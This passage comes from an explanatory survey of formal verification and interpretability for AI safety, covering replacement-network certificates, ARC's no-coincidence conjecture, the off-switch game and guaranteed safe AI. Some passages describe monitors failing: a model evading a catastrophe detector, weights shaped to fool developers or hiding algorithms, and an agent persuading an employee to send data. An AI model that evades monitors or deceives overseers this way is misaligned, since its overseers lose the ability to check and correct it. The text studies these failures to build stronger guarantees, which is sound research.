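For language models, researchers more often use sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal values at one layer from a small number of active features, each with a human-readable label. A transcoder uses such features to imitate the feed-forward part of a layer, which is the counterpart of the ReLU layers in the small networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calls both interpretable replacement networks, because people read the features of the replacement and attribute them to the model.

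The main example is a safety auditor who looks at these features to decide whether to block a request. For a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features concern pathogens. After a small change in wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff tested this effect on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared the twenty strongest features before and after paraphrasing, and averaged the overlap across layers. After one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap corresponds to about 11 to 18 shared features, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. After a language model rephrased the whole text, it corresponds to about 5 to 14.

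Stable features alone would prove little. A replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would score perfectly, whatever the model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certify that the replacement computes nearly the same thing as the model. For a set H of internal values around one sentence, they call a transcoder T δ-equivalent to the feed-forward part M if

|M(h)ⱼ − T(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for every h in H and every coordinate j

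For an autoencoder, h itself takes the place of M(h).

A small example shows how a verifier can prove such a limit. Let M(x) = ReLU(x) and T(x) = x/2 + 1/4, with x between −1 and 1. The largest difference between them is 1/4. Bounding each function separately puts M between 0 and 1 and T between −1/4 and 3/4, which guarantees only δ = 5/4. The verifier can prove the exact limit by subtracting T from M first and splitting the range of x at zero. The difference is then −x/2 − 1/4 on the left and x/2 − 1/4 on the right, and both stay between −1/4 and 1/4.

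Ladner and Althoff combine the model's layer and its replacement into one difference network and pass it to the verifier. A binary search finds the smallest bound δ on the difference that the verifier can prove, and an attack that searches for large differences gives a lower bound on the true δ. On GPT-2's autoencoders, the proved bound is below 1 at layer 1, about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own internal values. The bound rises in later layers, but so do the differences that the attacks find, so loose verification can't fully explain the rise.

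### Training replacements for verification

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 in two ways. They trained one version on the most harmful points an attack could find, and another with verification-aware training, which passes a whole set of values through the network at each step and penalizes the size of the resulting error set. The second method reduced the proved limit on the difference by about 90%. They report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is the same improvement multiplied over 768 coordinates. The average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9.

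This kind of retraining changes only the replacement, so the certificate is still about the original language model, whereas Gross's proposal to train away harmless noise would change the network itself.

Of a sentence's twenty strongest features, the verifier could guarantee only two or three to stay among the strongest throughout the neighborhood. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. When the model's computation changes, a faithful replacement should change its features too, but an auditor would still have few features to rely on.

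Each certificate also covers just one layer. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff form the convex hull of the internal values that paraphrases of a sentence produce there. A paraphrase they did not include could produce values outside this hull, where the certificate does not apply. Ideally, the verifier would start with all the paraphrases of the sentence and follow them through the model to the layer in question, but current verifiers can't do this for a whole language model.

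### From neighborhoods to all inputs

The cubic proof for Max-of-K also consists of guarantees about groups of inputs. It bounds accuracy because the groups together cover every possible sequence and the program has a count of the sequences in each group. A certificate for the neighborhood of a sentence does not include such a count.

Covering all of language with neighborhoods of this kind is infeasible. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. If every token had five synonyms, one neighborhood would contain about 60 million sequences, and covering all 10⁴⁷ would take more than 10³⁹ neighborhoods. Full coverage is realistic when the input has few dimensions. One set of networks in the 2026 competition consists of safety certificates for control systems with two to six inputs. The verifiers have to prove that these certificates work in every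 state within fixed limits. This is stronger than an accuracy bound, which allows exceptions.

The local certificates bound only the distance between the model and its interpretation. A performance bound also requires a bound on the interpretation's error, as in the triangle inequality from the first section.

### Crosscoder features

The attempt to extend compact proofs to crosscoders aims to cover a whole dataset. The proof stores the active features for each text and calculates how well the crosscoder's reconstruction predicts the right output. It then has to bound the distance between the reconstruction and the model, layer by layer.

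The second part takes little computation only if features don't interact. A crosscoder represents a model's internal values as a sum of features, but the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 3. The proof has to allow for this difference. One measure of the interaction is the ratio of the smaller contribution's size to the larger's, averaged over the data. In this example the ratio is two thirds. For attention, the corresponding assumption is that each head behaves as if only its strongest feature were present.

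Checking the interactions for every pair of n features takes about as much computation as n² runs of the model on a single token. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million runs, however large the dataset is. Brute force takes one run per token, so the proof can be shorter only for datasets of well over 100 million tokens. Language models train on far more than that. But even a successful proof would cover only the texts in the dataset.

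The bound for a whole model is still vacuous, but the interaction scores can indicate where the features leave something unexplained. They may also help find adversarial inputs, since two features that interact strongly but almost never occur together in the data could cause unexpected behavior when an input combines them.

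## Can statements about weights become alignment conjectures?

The local certificates and crosscoder proofs measure how closely an interpretation matches a language model, not whether the model does what its developers want. The proofs for small networks do cover this, because the right answer is easy to write down:

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

Turning this template into an alignment conjecture requires replacing "returns the maximum" with "behaves as intended". The difficulty is in defining the scoring function f and the input distribution D. The network M is already defined by its weights, which are a list of numbers whether there are 8,320 of them or a trillion.

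### Scoring behavior

For Max-of-K, f compares two integers. A developer could write an equally exact rule for an AI agent that operates a computer, such as never sending data to an address outside an approved list. A program can check the agent's output against this rule, but the rule leaves out most of what could go wrong. For example, an agent that obeys it could still persuade an employee to send the data.

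Another option is to let a second AI system do the scoring. ARC considers a "catastrophe detector" C, built for example from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate a model's output and return 1 if they judge it catastrophic. The detector is itself a fixed computation, so

E[ C(M(x)) ] ≤ ε

is a precise statement, even though nobody has defined a catastrophe. But if the model is more capable than the detector, it may find catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts. The statement could then be true, and even proved, while the model causes disasters.

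*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, lists "something to align to" among the ingredients ARC still needs. This would be a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and it could be too slow to compute in practice. The author considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One problem is distinguishing an AI that improves the world, as the user would eventually judge it, from one that influences the user into judging the world favorably.

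Harm may also not show up in any single output. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a reader gives the example of a chatbot that repeatedly validates the questionable ideas of young people who treat it as a mentor. The scoring function could cover whole conversations instead of single replies, but there would then be far more possible inputs.

Proving that a network follows narrow rules is still worthwhile, because each rule excludes a known failure and developers can add rules as they discover new failures. But no list of such rules is equivalent to "behaves as intended", so a theorem should name the rules it covers.

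### Choosing the inputs

Nobody can write down the distribution of requests a language model will receive, but a theorem can instead use a fixed collection of texts, or a generative model that produces similar ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* argues that it is safe to learn about the inputs from samples, even though ARC avoids sampling when it analyzes the network. Training may have shaped the weights to look good to the developers, or even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the data in this way. This argument is less convincing for inputs from people who search for ways to break a model.

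A bound for one distribution does say something about others. Suppose that no input is more than k times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one. Then

error under the new distribution ≤ k × error under the old one

The cubic proof for Max-of-4 certifies an accuracy of 95.3%, so the error could be as high as 4.7%. If some inputs become k times as likely, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 6% at k = 20, and at k = 22 the proof guarantees nothing. A proved error of one in a billion would still guarantee 99.9% accuracy at k = one million. A proof therefore stays useful when the input distribution changes only if its original bound is very tight, or if someone reweights the certificate program's groups of inputs and reruns it, as Gross suggested to Filan.

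A theorem that covers every input in a set doesn't require an input distribution, but even one harmless failure would make it false.

### A conjecture about one network

Once f and D are fixed, a conjecture about a particular network M₀ could have this form:

there is a string π such that V(M₀, π) ≥ b

V is a sound certificate program and π is the interpretation, as in the group proofs. Nobody seems to have published such a statement as a conjecture, but all its parts already exist.

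V has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, someone could write a program that returns b for M₀ and zero for every other network. If M₀ performs that well, the program is sound and takes almost no time to run. All the difficulty would be in the soundness argument, which would have to prove the bound for M₀ by some other means. The convention of ignoring the length of this argument works only if the argument doesn't depend on the particular weights.

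Once somebody finds a suitable string, running V on it proves the conjecture. Refuting the conjecture can be harder. If random tests show that the network's true performance is below b, the conjecture is almost certainly false, since V never overstates performance. But if the network performs well and nobody finds a suitable string, either none exists or the search missed it.

ARC's 432-weight network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers would be a good first candidate. Its accuracy is about 95%, and ARC cannot yet explain it. One could choose a certificate program for small recurrent networks and ask whether any interpretation proves an accuracy such as 90%.

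For an AI agent, f could be 1 when the agent contacts no unapproved address, and b could be 1 − 10⁻⁹. Existing methods are far from proving such a bound. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of inputs uncertified, which is 47 million times the share this bound allows.

However, proving that a model avoids one kind of harm may be easier than proving that it gets every answer right. Many of the inputs that the cubic proof fails to certify contain numbers just below the maximum, and a wrong answer on those inputs would likely be one of those numbers. If f counted any answer within 5 of the maximum as correct, the program could probably certify most of these inputs. Safety conditions may have similarly wide margins, though nobody knows how often they do.

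### A conjecture about a class of networks

A proof about one network covers only those weights, and developers retrain their models all the time. The soundness argument still applies after retraining, but the new network may need a new interpretation. One can therefore ask how often a training procedure T produces a network with a good proof. If s is the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, the conjecture is

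Pr over s [ there is a π such that V(T(s), π) ≥ b ] ≥ 1 − δ

This conjecture is also an unpublished illustration, but existing experiments bear on it. For the group S₅, the program and search procedure of Wu and colleagues succeeded for 45 of 100 networks at b = 0.95. A better search might raise that number, but the program could hardly certify networks whose structure it doesn't describe. The Max-of-K proofs carried over to new seeds much more reliably.

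A more ambitious conjecture would be that every network that never fails has a short proof of that fact, whatever its weights. For general ReLU networks this would imply NP = coNP, so a believable conjecture has to be weaker. The conjecture above covers only networks that training is likely to produce. ARC's conjecture instead covers every circuit but allows the verifier to make mistakes.

### ARC's no-coincidence conjecture

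The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated its conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

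ARC makes the principle precise for reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes its possible inputs. A circuit C that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has this property because it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

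The conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier V exists that reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

- for every circuit with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept, and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. Take n = 20. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in twenty zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of 2⁻²⁰ of producing an output that ends in twenty zeros. About a million of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

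(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ exp(−2ⁿ)

which is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰ for n = 20. ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, each gate being one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits. Even among all of them, one would not expect a single circuit to have property P by luck. Those that do have it, such as the circuit that flips every bit, must have some structure, and the conjecture is that a short string can always point this structure out.

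V can misclassify some circuits. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ essentially different inputs end in n zeros, so the expected number whose outputs also end in n zeros is 1, and the chance that there are none is about 37%. V has to accept every circuit of this kind that has property P. If V can't distinguish those circuits from the others of this kind, it has to accept the others too. This is allowed because circuits of this kind are a tiny fraction of random circuits.

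With 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see how property P encodes hard problems, take any formula F with n variables. Build a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips all of z if F(x) is false. If F(x) is true for some x, the circuit leaves z = 0 unchanged and property P fails. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when F has no solution. (ARC's footnote accidentally has the opposite.)

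ARC tried several simpler versions before this one. At first it considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But deep random circuits often have a constant output anyway, and V could test a few inputs without any advice. ARC also tried graphs with surprisingly many triangles and could prove the principle for them, but for reasons it found uninteresting.

### Evidence, doubts and later work

ARC experimented with small circuits that have property P, and in each case it was obvious from the circuit why the property held. This may not be true of larger circuits. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to a reply from ARC in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

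One critic argues that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. If a program runs for exactly 100 steps and stops, there may be no shorter explanation than running it. ARC replies that one has to count how many chances a coincidence had to occur. Among the 1,024 programs that ten bits can specify, an event with a 1% probability should happen about ten times, and none of these cases needs a reason. The principle applies only when coincidences happen far more often than chance predicts.

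*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up by an independent writer, shows how to make the verifier, V, stricter. It translates the question of whether V wrongly accepted a circuit into a question about a second circuit, and runs V on that one too. Under an extra assumption, each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes. If that fraction is one half, seven rounds reduce mistakes from 1% of circuits to less than 0.01%. However, the limits on advice length and running time grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

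The follow-up states a belief that the conjecture is false but notes that a disproof would be hard to find. If NP equaled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. A disproof would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A proof is unlikely too. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Researchers could still propose a particular verifier and look for circuits on which it fails.

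### From circuits to trained weights

The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network also has a very surprising property. Its errors on the training data are far smaller than a random network's. If every surprising property of a computation has an explanation, so does this one. ARC says it might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

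Even if the conjecture is true, it would not show that any particular network is safe. It concerns circuits instead of trained weights, and V may accept a circuit without property P. A reader of the post sketched a version for transformers, in which V accepts, given suitable advice, every transformer that predicts some text-generating process well, and rejects 99% of random ones. This is closer to the intended use, but it may have the same flaw as ARC's first attempt. The advice could be just a choice of test set, since a good model does well on most test sets and a random one presumably does well on none.

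ARC's conjecture about matching random sampling comes closer, and in one version it applies directly to training. An explaining algorithm E runs alongside the training algorithm T and uses the same random seed s. It may take at most a constant factor longer than training. The estimator G receives the weights T(s) and the explanation E(s), and on average over seeds and questions c it must satisfy

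E[ (G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − average output)² ] ≤ ε² · E[ variance of the output ]

The average and the variance are taken over the network's random inputs. G must also be "mechanistic" in ARC's informal sense, so the statement isn't fully precise. If explaining a network took as long as training it, developers would need twice the compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

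Watching the training may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from running it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, if someone could hide an algorithm in a network's weights this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The same obstacle applies to compact proofs, since a good π might exist for such a network but be impossible to find from the weights alone. Someone who had recorded the structure as it formed during training might still have one.

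Size is therefore mostly a problem for finding proofs. Checking a proof of the kind Gross hopes for would take about as much computation as reading the weights and the data once, which is feasible even for a model with a trillion weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director calls it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but gives less than even odds to ARC's second bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the network by training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete, and thinks that if ARC fails, it may well know within 6 to 12 months.

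So far, ARC's best results are for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that the advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, so that the methods for random networks also apply to trained ones.

### Theorems about idealized agents

Alignment researchers have also proved theorems that don't mention weights. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that is unsure whether an action would be good for a human. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If U is the action's value to the human, and the human knows U and chooses rationally, then

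E[ max(U, 0) ] ≥ max( E[U], 0 )

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful.

The conclusion depends on how often the human chooses wrongly. If that probability is e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act without asking when e is above 0.4. The conclusion also assumes that the robot maximizes the human's expected utility, which training a network doesn't guarantee.

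| Statement | What it assumes | What it would tell us about a deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for one network | Exact weights, a written scoring function and input distribution | How well that network scores on those inputs |
| Conjecture about a training procedure | The same, plus a fixed certificate program | How likely the next network is to have a good proof |
| No-coincidence conjecture | Random reversible circuits as a model of computation | Nothing directly, but whether explanations are worth looking for |
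| Off-switch theorem | An agent that maximizes expected utility, and a human who usually chooses well | How it would treat its off switch, if it behaves like that agent |

The two approaches could in principle work together. The group proofs analyze an idealized network and then bound the distance between it and the real one. Similarly, one could prove a theorem about an idealized agent and then bound how far the deployed system departs from it, though nobody has such a bound for a large model.

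### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader program with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the template above, the specification corresponds to f, and the world model covers both the inputs and the consequences of the outputs.

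Compact proofs could serve as one kind of verifier. Louis Jaburi, who helped develop the group proofs, presented them and the work of Gross and colleagues in the program's seminar series. But the program doesn't always require a proof about weights. For instance, a large, opaque AI could design a small controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within limits. Engineers would then check the controller and its proof, so the size of the AI's network would not matter.

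Critics object mainly to the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, a proof that a molecule is harmless would require a reliable model of the human body.

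Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact. It can allow a range of values for whatever is uncertain, and the proof must then hold for the whole range. This works best for systems with few interacting parts. The guarantee weakens as the range widens, as in a pessimal ablation, and eventually becomes vacuous. The program is therefore more promising for a grid controller than for a general-purpose assistant.

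### What AI theorem provers could contribute

Both approaches need far more proofs than people can write by hand. AI systems that prove theorems could help by formalizing soundness arguments, inventing new inequalities and searching for interpretation strings. A proof assistant can check their work, so nobody has to trust them. Developers could safely give the search for strings to an AI they don't trust, because a faulty string can only weaken a sound bound.

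These systems improved quickly in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems whose main results, by its account, had not advanced for at least a decade (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI also released formal proofs of all ten in Lean, with no steps left unproved. The computation cost about $2,000, by the company's account in Scientific American. The magazine also reported that many experts who read the nearly 250-page manuscript grew frustrated with its lack of academic rigor. This criticism is compatible with the Lean proofs, because a proof can be formally correct and still badly explained.

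Epoch AI points out that such announcements can't be used to compare models, and recommends benchmarks that set the problems in advance and report every result. Its list of recent achievements includes an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which Levent Alpöge says he discovered with Claude Fable 5. Such a counterexample can be very hard to find but easy to check, much like an interpretation string.

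Compact proofs also need people or machines to formalize arguments that are already known. A public benchmark from Lean tests this with problems that are hard to formalize but usually not open. In a September 2026 copy of its leaderboard, the best system, Axiom Prover, had solved 264. Formalizing a soundness argument such as the one for the cubic proof, which takes a few pages of ordinary mathematics, looks like a similar task.

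Statements about weights may suit AI provers less well than famous open problems do. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists the fields in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results, including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and lattice cryptography. Mathematicians chose the questions in those fields partly because they expected an interesting answer. Nobody chose a network's weights this way, and some true statements about them may have no proof much shorter than brute force, in which case even a better prover couldn't find a short one.

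A proof assistant also can't check whether a theorem matches what its users meant. If the Lean definition of "correct answer" accidentally referred to the network's own output, an AI could prove 100% accuracy in one line. A person would notice this immediately for Max-of-K. But a specification of acceptable behavior for an AI agent might be thousands of lines long, and people would have to read it as carefully as they would otherwise have read the proof.

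### Extracting a program instead

If the weights are the obstacle, developers could try to replace the network with ordinary code. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests training a network to discover how to do a task, extracting the algorithm as code, and proving the code correct. The proof would then concern the program people use, so it would not need to bound the distance between the program and the network.

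Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Their method turns a network's internal states into whole numbers, lists the next state for each state and input, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the list. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve.

For Max-of-K, the extracted program would be a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far. The loop is easy to verify and, unlike the trained networks, correct on every input. So when the algorithm is simple, nobody would need to deploy the original network, and a compact proof about it is mainly useful for research.

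Programmers can already write simple algorithms without extracting them from a network. Much of what a language model stores consists of facts and associations, and a program that contained them all might be as long as the list of weights and no easier to understand. Proving the extracted code correct would also require a specification, which leaves the problem of defining intended behavior.

Partial extraction may be more realistic. Developers could extract only the part of a network that decides whether to take a risky action, verify it as code, and leave the rest unchanged. But if the original network can still bypass the verified code, a guarantee requires a proof that it never does.
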